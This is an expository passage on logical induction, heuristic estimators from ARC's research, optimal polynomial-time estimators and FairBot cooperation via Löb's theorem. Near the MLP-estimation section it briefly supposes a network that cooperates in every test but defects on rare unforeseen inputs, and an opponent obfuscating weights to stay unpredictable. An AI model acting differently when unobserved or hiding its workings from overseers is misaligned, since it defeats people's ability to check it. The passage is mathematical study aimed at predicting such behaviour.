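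The paper's algorithm passes the generalised test by choosing between reference classes. A sentence belongs to many classes, such as claims about first digits or claims with an even number of symbols, and the frequency of truth may differ between them. For each candidate credence P, the algorithm goes through every short program Y that picks out a class containing the sentence, and treats Y as a possible objection to P. It looks for another short program X whose class also contains the sentence, and compares P with the frequency of truth among the sentences in both classes that it has had time to settle. If some X makes the difference small enough to be due to chance, the objection fails. The algorithm returns the P whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any other candidate.

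If a sequence behaves like flips of a coin with bias p, the probability p passes every test, because every subsequence that a test can pick out has a frequency near p. Any other probability eventually fails, because a test can pick out the whole sequence and compare its frequency with that probability. The difference between the two stays the same as more cases are settled, so it looks less and less like luck.

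This algorithm gives one answer per sentence, so the only way to give it more time on a sentence ψ is to ask about a longer equivalent, such as "not not ψ" or "not not not not ψ". As these equivalents get longer, its credences approach 1 if ψ is provable and 0 if ψ is refutable. If ψ is neither, Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the credences converge. They also asked whether a program could pass the generalised test while its credences converged to a coherent distribution. A year later, logical induction met a version of both requirements by giving every sentence a new credence each day.

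### Credences as prices

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Each entry is her credence in that sentence on that day, and also the price at which she must buy or sell shares in it. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If her credence in a sentence φ is 0.75 today, anyone may buy a share in φ from her, or sell her one, for 75 cents.

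The reasoner gets her information from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database would also qualify. She aims to assign accurate probabilities to sentences long before they reach the list.

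A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that takes today's prices and all earlier ones and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy, with negative numbers for sales. For example, one strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by 0.1, it buys 0.1 shares of φ and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ", and if φ is more expensive, it does the opposite. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Other definitions of efficiency would also work, and a stricter one would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

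The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" would profit from any difference in their prices, even though it contains no information about what φ means. A trader can deal in a single pattern and ignore the rest of mathematics, whereas Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which also combines a large collection of programs, requires each one to predict everything the reasoner will observe. A trader can also make its demand for one sentence depend on the price of another. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this feature a quirk, because one would normally leave such adjustments to the market.

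### Shares that may never pay out

A share has no obvious value while its sentence is unsettled. Under the simplest rule, it would pay $1 when the sentence reaches the list, and nothing until then. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out that prices would then measure whether a sentence is provable. PA proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency, so shares in both would be worthless, even though one of the two must be true.

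Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every world that is still plausible. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A sentence that begins with "every" or "some" counts as a single unit, much as "H implies E" does for Garber. A program can therefore test plausibility for any finite set of sentences with truth tables alone.

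Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which a certain digit of π is both 0 and 1 can stay plausible until the list contains enough to rule it out. Plausible worlds are similar to Hacking's personally possible worlds, except that discarding one depends on a mechanical test rather than on what a particular person has recognised.

A trader's net worth in a given world is the cash it has received, minus the cash it has spent, plus the value of its shares in that world. Shares it has sold count as debts. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a sequence of credences that satisfies this criterion.

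Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence reaches the list on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in the worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2 its shares are worth nothing. On day 10 those worlds stop being plausible. The trader has now spent $5 on shares worth $10, and gains another 50 cents each day after that. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

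A trader can also profit from sentences that never reach the list. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If those prices persisted, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

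The lower limit stops a trader from succeeding just by taking ever larger risks, for instance by doubling its stake after every loss. The criterion allows limited profits, such as those of the bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Some trader has the 87,653rd digit of π written into its program and can profit while the market's price is wrong. But once the deductive process has settled the digit, the price must approach the truth, since otherwise a trader that bought sentences on the list would exploit the market. The informed trader's total winnings are therefore finite. Because it allows limited profits, the criterion also places no constraint on any single day. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and left the other days alone.

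### How a gap in prices closes

Suppose φ costs 0.50 and "not φ" costs 0.30. A trader that buys one share of each pays 0.80. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is always worth 1:

| | φ is true | φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of φ | 1 | 0 |
| Share of "not φ" | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of both | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Profit | 0.20 | 0.20 |

This is arbitrage, a profit from inconsistent prices that does not depend on which sentence is true. If the two prices instead added up to 1.20, a trader could sell one share of each, receive 1.20 and owe exactly 1.

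One simple trader covers both cases. Let g be 1 minus the sum of the two prices, and let the trader buy g shares of each sentence, which means selling when g is negative. It spends g × (1 − g), its shares are worth g, and its profit is g². At the prices above, it buys 0.2 shares of each, spends 16 cents and gains 4 cents. It never loses money in any plausible world. If a gap of 0.20 or more appeared on infinitely many days, its profits would have no upper limit and it would exploit the market. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so a gap that large can appear on only finitely many days. The same is true for a gap of any fixed size, however small, so the sum of the two prices must converge to 1.

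Arbitrage takes more care when truth tables alone do not show that exactly one of two sentences is true. A trader that buys both "this digit is even" and "this digit is odd" has to wait for the deductive process to prove that exactly one is true. Until then, some plausible worlds make both false, and in those worlds the trader has lost its money. If it traded on a new pair every day and the proofs took longer and longer, its unsettled bets would accumulate and its possible losses would have no limit. The proofs in *Logical Induction* avoid this by having such traders track their open bets and limit the total size of those bets.

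A similar argument shows why nobody can keep a logical inductor's credences swinging, as Demski's troll does to a reasoner that conditions on theorems. Suppose the price of x keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.8. A trader can buy a share near 0.2, sell it near 0.8, and make about 60 cents on each swing, whether or not x is true. It has to limit its holdings, because buying more shares on each swing would put more money at risk each time. If it never holds more than one share, it can never be down by more than the price of that share, but its profits would grow without limit if the swings never stopped. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so each of its prices must settle.

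### Why trades must vary continuously

The criterion is useful only if some program can satisfy it. One obstacle is that today's trades depend on today's prices, but the reasoner has to choose those prices with the trades in mind.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence χ, "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and each share is worth $1. Otherwise, χ is false and its shares are worthless. A trader that buys one share of χ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise makes at least 50 cents, whatever price the reasoner sets.

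The framework rules out this trader by requiring the number of shares to vary continuously with prices. A permitted trader could buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at exactly 50 cents. χ would be false at that price, so selling it would be profitable, but the trader in effect sees prices with limited precision and cannot tell 50 cents from a price very slightly lower. Strategies consist of formulas built from prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division whose divisor is always at least 1. All such formulas are continuous, but they can approximate a sudden switch as closely as one likes.

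### Prices that one strategy cannot beat

One component of the algorithm, the market maker, takes a single strategy and finds prices at which that strategy makes almost no profit. The strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, and the market maker sets the price of every other sentence to 0.

The argument that suitable prices exist starts with any prices and adjusts them. It adds to each sentence's price the number of shares of that sentence the strategy would buy (a negative number if it would sell), then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The sum mixes shares with dollars, but it has the right effect, raising the price of whatever the strategy buys and lowering the price of whatever it sells.

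The prices of two sentences can be represented as a point in a square, and the prices of k sentences as a point in a k-dimensional cube. The adjustment maps every point of the cube to a point in the same cube, and it is continuous because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any such map leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, for each sentence, the strategy either makes no trade, buys at exactly $1, or sells at exactly $0. A share bought for $1 can never be worth more than that, and a share sold for $0 brings in no money, so the strategy makes no profit in any world.

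For example, suppose a strategy combines two parts. One is the arbitrage above, which buys g shares each of φ and "not φ". The other buys 0.6 − P(φ) shares of φ, so it trades as though φ were 60% likely. The arbitrage alone would stop trading at any two prices that add up to 1. The combined strategy stops only when φ costs 0.60 and "not φ" costs 0.40, so these become the day's prices. Although the second part doesn't trade "not φ", its estimate for φ also determines the price of "not φ", because the arbitrage stops only when the two prices add up to 1.

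Brouwer's theorem does not provide a method for finding the fixed point, whose prices may not be fractions. The market maker therefore searches through all lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Such a list exists close to the fixed point because the strategy's profit varies continuously with the prices. The market maker can recognise it because only finitely many combinations of truth values affect the profit. The strategy can therefore gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so its total profit always stays below $1.

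### Combining all the traders

So far, the prices prevent only one trader from exploiting the market, but there are infinitely many efficient traders. A component called the trading firm combines them all into a single trader.

The firm first needs a list of efficient traders. No program can always tell whether another program is efficient, so the firm lists every pairing of a program with an explicit time limit, such as n³ + 5 steps on day n. If the program produces a valid strategy within the limit, the firm uses it. Otherwise, that pairing makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list. On day n, the firm uses only the first n entries.

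A third component, the budgeter, limits each trader's losses before the firm combines their trades. Otherwise, one reckless trader could lose more than all the others gained. The firm uses many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy makes the same trades as the original until a trade could push its losses past its budget in some plausible world. The budgeter shrinks that trade to what the copy can afford, and the copy stops trading from the next day.

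The firm then multiplies the trades of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results for all the copies. If every copy lost its entire budget, the firm would lose $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b.

Now suppose an efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses would be limited, so a copy with a large enough budget would never have to stop trading, and that copy's profits would grow without limit. If the trader were tenth on the list and needed a $5 budget, the firm would receive 1/32,768 of the copy's profits, or about $30 for every million dollars. Even this small share would grow without limit, while all the other copies together could cost the firm no more than $2. The firm would therefore exploit the market too.

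On each day of the full algorithm, the firm uses the earlier prices to build its combined strategy, and the market maker then finds prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. Those prices are the reasoner's credences for the day. The firm's total profit stays below $1 in every world, so the firm does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does. This proves that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor.

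The proof also limits what each trader can win. The firm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on its other copies, so the k-th trader's copy with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the arbitrage trader is tenth on the list. It never loses anything, so a budget of $1 is enough, and its winnings after it joins must stay below 3 × 2¹¹, or $6,144. It wins 4 cents each time the gap of 0.20 recurs, so that can happen on fewer than 153,600 days. The guarantee can therefore take a long time to have an effect, and it is weaker for traders further down the list.

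### Updating without Bayes' rule

When the deductive process adds a theorem to its list, the theorem affects prices only through the traders and the budgeter. The algorithm has no step that conditions on new theorems. The market maker does not use the list because it limits profits in every world, plausible or not.

Some traders check the list, as far as their time limits allow, and buy every sentence they find there. Their buying raises the price of φ. Other traders may still be selling φ, but they now lose 10 cents in every plausible world on each share they sell at 90 cents. As a trader's losses grow, its copies run out of money, starting with those with the smallest budgets. These copies also have the largest weights, so each extra dollar of losses halves the trader's remaining weight. The sellers' influence shrinks, and the price of φ approaches 1.

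The theorem also changes what earlier bets are worth. Suppose a copy with a budget of $1 had bought two shares of φ at 0.40 each and made no other trades. It would have lost 80 cents in the worlds where φ is false, so it could risk only another 20 cents. Once φ is on the list, those worlds are no longer plausible. The copy is $1.20 ahead in all the others, so it can risk $2.20. Its weight stays the same, but it can make larger bets, and the firm's list includes traders that raise their stakes as they win. Wealth, and with it influence over prices, therefore shifts towards traders whose bets turn out well.

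Prices can also move on days when no relevant theorem is proved, because a new trader joins the firm every day and may trade on a pattern that the others have missed. This resembles someone thinking of a new hypothesis, which a Bayesian with a fixed prior never does. But Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well their framework handles old evidence, such as the shift in Mercury's orbit.

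A logical inductor sets each day's prices through a new search that balances the demands of many traders at once, so it has no counterpart to the Bayesian rule for exactly how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. In their 2017 article, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism "is not very transparent", and that there may be a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

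### Conditional prices

Although the algorithm does not use Bayes' rule, one can still calculate conditional credences from its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of A given B in the usual way, as P(A and B) divided by P(B), except that they set it to 1 if the result would be more than 1 or if P(B) is 0.

The cap is needed because prices on a given day can be incoherent. On day 17, for instance, the market might price "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01 if no trader with enough influence has yet exploited the fact that "A and B" implies B. Without the cap, the credence in A given B would be 1,200%.

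Traders can bet on a conditional price using ordinary shares. Suppose a share of B costs 50 cents and a share of "A and B" costs 30 cents, so the price of A given B is 60 cents. A trader buys one share of "A and B" for 30 cents and sells 0.6 shares of B, also for 30 cents. If B is false, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If B is true, the trader owes 60 cents on the shares it sold and holds a share worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. This is the same as buying a share of A for 60 cents and getting the money back if B is false.

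Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning preserves the logical induction criterion, even though it can produce strange prices like the one on day 17. If a market is a logical inductor over some axioms, its prices conditional on B form a logical inductor over those axioms plus B. The reasoner can also condition on one more sentence each day, and so take on infinitely many axioms. For example, conditioning a logical inductor over pure logic on the axioms of PA, one by one, produces a logical inductor over PA.

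A logical inductor is still not a Bayesian. If B reaches the list tomorrow, a Bayesian's new credence in A will equal today's credence in A given B, but a logical inductor's new price for A may differ from today's price for A given B, because the criterion does not specify how prices must change from one day to the next.

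## Can a heuristic argument justify an estimate without a proof?

A logical inductor's prices depend on which traders have done well on past sentences. Mathematicians can often make a good estimate without any such record, by reasoning from the structure of the problem and guessing only what they can't work out. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a program could assess such arguments as reliably as existing programs check proofs. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use arguments of this kind to predict the behaviour of neural networks.

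A heuristic argument can combine ordinary deduction with one kind of guess, the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the probabilities of A and B, but nothing about how A and B are related, multiplies the two probabilities to estimate the chance of both. If they later find a connection, they revise the estimate.

### Twin primes below a million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem implies that a number near n has a chance of about 1/ln n of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for every n below a million gives about 6,247 pairs. The true number is 8,169, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (*Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n*).

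If the primality of n and the primality of n + 2 were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 80, the square root of 6,247. A shortfall of 1,922 is far too large to be chance, so the two must be related, and divisibility explains how. Under independence, n and n + 2 would both be odd 1/4 of the time, but they are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. Similarly, neither would be a multiple of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact, one of them is a multiple of 3 unless n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the probability is only 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

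| Divisibility taken into account | Latest factor | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| By 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| By every prime | | 8,248 |

The factors for all the odd primes multiply to about 0.660, so the full correction is about 1.32. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that no further correction matters in the long run. PrimePages' *Twin Primes* gives their estimate of the number of twin prime pairs below a million as 8,248, which is 79 (about 1%) too many. Below ten billion, the error is under 0.005%.

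None of this proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, although the heuristic argument gives that claim probability 1. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when Han (2026) interviewed Weijie Su of OpenAI in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. Su had proved, with the help of an AI model, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart.

A heuristic argument can also assign probability 1 to a false claim. The same first step predicts about 6,247 pairs of consecutive primes n and n + 1 below a million, and infinitely many in all. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The heuristic probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection.

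Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ gives a less obvious example. For n = 4, the simplest heuristic gives a 2.8% chance that any solution in positive whole numbers exists. For n = 3, it makes a solution practically certain, with about three expected among values up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen about 5% of the time if the heuristic were right. But a formula turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability drops from 1 to 0.

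### What an estimator should do

A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and has no opinion unless the proof is valid. Christiano, Neyman and Xu define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and always returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). It does not have to find the arguments itself. They wanted it to meet six conditions:

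- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- A proof that Y ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from being negative, whatever other arguments Π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

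They knew of no estimator that met all six, and simple candidates show why it is hard. One returns the midpoint of the best proved lower and upper bounds on a quantity. It respects proofs, but its estimates of the parts need not sum to its estimate of the total. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products is 1, so the estimates should total 1, but they total 2.

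Another candidate estimator starts from independence and corrects for correlations identified in the arguments. It needs a rule for what to presume about three quantities when the arguments establish only how each pair is related. A natural rule, which generalises the presumption of independence, is to set their third-order cumulant to zero. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its average, the second-order cumulant of a pair is their covariance, and the third-order cumulant measures any relation among the three that the covariances don't capture. But this rule can produce negative probabilities, which breaks the condition about proofs. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, each with probability ⅓. No two can happen together, so each pair has covariance 0 − ⅑. The estimated chance that all three happen is then 3 × ⅓ × (−⅑) + (⅓)³, or −2/27. An estimator that Christiano and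 colleagues built on cumulants in 2022 often failed in the same way.

They left out the attractive condition that a valid argument should never make an estimate worse, because a true and relevant observation can do exactly that. In the table of twin primes, accounting only for the fact that n + 2 is odd whenever n is changes the estimate from 1,922 pairs too few to 4,325 too many.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

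*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, for a total of 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty move it to the correct answer, 78.

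If Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π, the paper asks that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before seeing the proof about √101, the estimator should therefore put its later estimate at 90. If it expected the proof to raise its estimate, it should have raised it already. The paper calls this iterated estimation. Under a companion condition, error orthogonality, the estimator should also expect its error on Y given Π to be uncorrelated with its estimate of any quantity X from arguments in Π, since it could use such a correlation to improve its estimate of Y.

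Even under these conditions, someone can skew the estimate by choosing which arguments to present. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more. Proving only those nine raises the estimate from 90 to 109.5, and proving only the other eleven lowers it to 58.5. This closely resembles Demski's troll, though here the effect ends once all twenty digits are known.

The conditions may also be too easy to satisfy. An estimator could check whether it is estimating its own output and, if so, return its current estimate of Y. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with their actual average over a known distribution of problems. An estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a predictor X if (Y − f(Y)) × X averages zero over that distribution. Otherwise, adding some multiple of X to the estimate would reduce its average squared error.

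This version conflicts with respect for proofs. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products of its entries, so a matrix with only positive entries has a positive permanent. The 2024 paper uses linear regression to build an estimator of permanents that is accurate with respect to three predictors, but it sometimes gives negative estimates for these matrices. A more natural estimator built from the same predictors avoids negative estimates but is not accurate. In another problem, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. The paper concludes that defining unpredictable errors in terms of averages is unlikely to succeed, and leaves open what should replace that definition.

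### Does every coincidence have a reason?

Heuristic estimators would have limited use if many surprising facts were true for no reason, because no argument could correct their estimates of those facts. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without sending two inputs to the same output.

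Suppose a circuit on 3n bits never maps an input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and a random scrambling would send each one to such an output with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about a million inputs and an expected 1,024 such outputs, so the chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones.

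Under the conjecture, there is a fast program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice and decides whether to accept. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. If the 99% were replaced with 100%, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, so the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

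The program's acceptance of a circuit is weaker than a proof that the circuit has the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ combinations of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit, so the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. The program has to accept all such circuits because it cannot tell which of them have the property. Its advice can therefore show that the property would not be an outrageous coincidence, even when the property is more likely false than true.

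### Predicting a network from its weights

ARC's clearest success so far is in estimating the average output of a neural network without running it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made of layers of n units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with 0. The weights are random but known, and the problem is to estimate the average output over random inputs.

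The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many inputs and average the results. Wu and colleagues' algorithm instead starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution by its cumulants up to some chosen order and drops the rest. It uses an exact rule for how weighted sums transform cumulants, and a series approximation for the simple functions between those sums. Each higher order takes more computation but, in wide enough networks, cuts the error by a further factor of about n.

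Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

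The advantage is greatest for rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 runs, sampling will usually miss an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs and estimate its probability as 0. The algorithm's typical error at that level was under 30%. A player who has an opponent's network could in principle use such a method to estimate how often the network will defect on inputs she cannot foresee, even if it cooperates in every test she has time to run.

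But the guarantee is an average over random weights, and the weights of a useful trained network are far from random. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to watch training, record structure as it appears, and give it to the estimator as advice. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The overview also warns that someone might obfuscate the weights so thoroughly that no fast observer could learn more from them than from the network's outputs. Watching the training is meant to avoid this problem, but an opponent who wanted to be unpredictable would have no reason to let anyone watch.

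### The best estimate on average

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, judges an estimator only by its results. The setting is a function f that may be hard to compute and, for each size k, a probability distribution over questions x. An algorithm P that runs in polynomial time, the same standard of efficiency as for traders, is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such algorithm Q,

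E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + δ(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and the allowance δ(k) shrinks at a specified rate as k grows.

Suppose the questions are programs and f(x) is 1 if program x cooperates and 0 if it defects. If 70% of the programs with some easily recognised feature cooperate, answering 0.5 for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.25, while answering 0.7 gives 0.21. An estimator that kept answering 0.5 could not be optimal if such programs stayed common at every size. More generally, any pattern that a fast algorithm can find in an optimal estimator's errors must fade as k grows, because correcting for a lasting pattern would produce a better estimator. This property resembles the accuracy condition in ARC's 2024 paper, but applies to every fast predictor instead of a chosen few.

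Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some settings and that they obey close counterparts of many laws of probability. They need no arguments, and the definition doesn't require them to show why an answer is likely. It also doesn't constrain the answer to any one question. If each question's probability shrinks fast enough, changing a single answer at each size makes no difference in the limit. The definition doesn't help with a lone question such as the twin prime conjecture, because a program with the right answer written into it would be optimal.

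### Learning from a record

ARC's overview illustrates the difference between heuristic estimation and learning from experience with an example about prime factors. A number is even-type if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and odd-type otherwise. The problem is to estimate the difference between the fractions of even-type and odd-type numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 of even type and 480 of odd type. Sampling puts the difference at 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A heuristic estimator that presumes the types are independent and equally likely expects no surplus among the unchecked numbers, so it puts the difference at 40/2³⁰, which is almost 0. If that presumption is wrong, correcting the heuristic estimate takes an argument, whereas more data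 is enough to correct the sampling estimate.

A logical inductor learns more like the sampler, but from any kind of pattern its traders can exploit. The 2022 paper points out that the inductor would not automatically raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture when shown the heuristic argument. It would come to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well on other questions. But logical induction has a working algorithm and a proof that no efficient trader can exploit the inductor. No one has either for a general heuristic estimator.

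All three approaches have gaps for a player who faces an opponent only once. A logical inductor will give her a probability that her opponent cooperates, but its guarantees are about the long run and don't limit how wrong its current probability may be. An optimal estimator is reliable on average over a distribution of programs, but her opponent may have picked an exception. A heuristic estimator could use facts about this particular program, such as that two of its parts always agree, even if she had never seen a similar program. But its estimate would still be open to revision, and she would have to worry about who had chosen the arguments it used.

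## What can an agent prove about an opponent whose program it can read?

A player who has her opponent's program can search for a proof that it will cooperate, just as she might search for a proof about a digit of π. Unlike a heuristic estimate, a proof is not open to revision. But the opponent may also be searching for a proof about her, in which case each player's move depends on what the other can prove about that move.

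### Programs that recognise their copies

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players submit programs. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of DefectBot, which ignores its input and always defects, because no program can get a payoff of more than 1 against DefectBot.

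Two copies of CliqueBot also form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. (A program can reproduce its own code by quining.) Two copies get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. Defection dominates in the ordinary game because the opponent's move stays the same whatever the player does, but here a player who changes her program may also change her opponent's move.

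In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had already described such a program. They object that it is brittle. If one CliqueBot has an extra space in its code, it and the original defect against each other and get 1 each. The players therefore have to agree in advance on the exact text. A player could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to work out for herself which programs belong on it. LaVictoire et al. (2014) likewise note that earlier ways to cooperate required identical or nearly identical programs.

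### Judging an opponent by its move

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. It ignores how the opponent's code is written.

A program that followed this rule literally would never finish against DefectBot, because it would keep searching through longer and longer proofs. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the players as formulas of arithmetic rather than as programs that run. FairBot counts as cooperating if a suitable proof exists, whether or not anyone finds it.

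If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and since PA is sound, the opponent does. FairBot's payoff can therefore be 1, 3 or 5, but never 0.

FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious. Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". By FairBot's definition, φ is true exactly when PA proves φ. Both copies cooperate if there is a proof and defect if there is none, and either outcome seems consistent. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, so both copies cooperate.

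### Löb's theorem

The provability box □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it proves anyway, even though the implication is true of every sentence if PA is sound. When φ is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to "PA is consistent". This case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

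The proof uses three facts about PA:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation.
- PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because one can join the two proofs.
- PA proves □A → □□A, because PA can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

The proof also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any sentence φ, the method gives a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

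1. By the construction of ψ, PA proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. By the first fact, PA proves that the sentence in step 1 is provable. Applying the second fact twice gives □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By the third fact, □ψ → □□ψ. Combining this with step 2 gives □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. The sentence in step 4 is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
6. By the first fact, PA proves □ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 give φ.

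### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose two people have written FairBot separately. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves □A → B from the definitions, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A. Similarly, PA proves □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields proofs of A and of B, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and the two FairBots cooperate.

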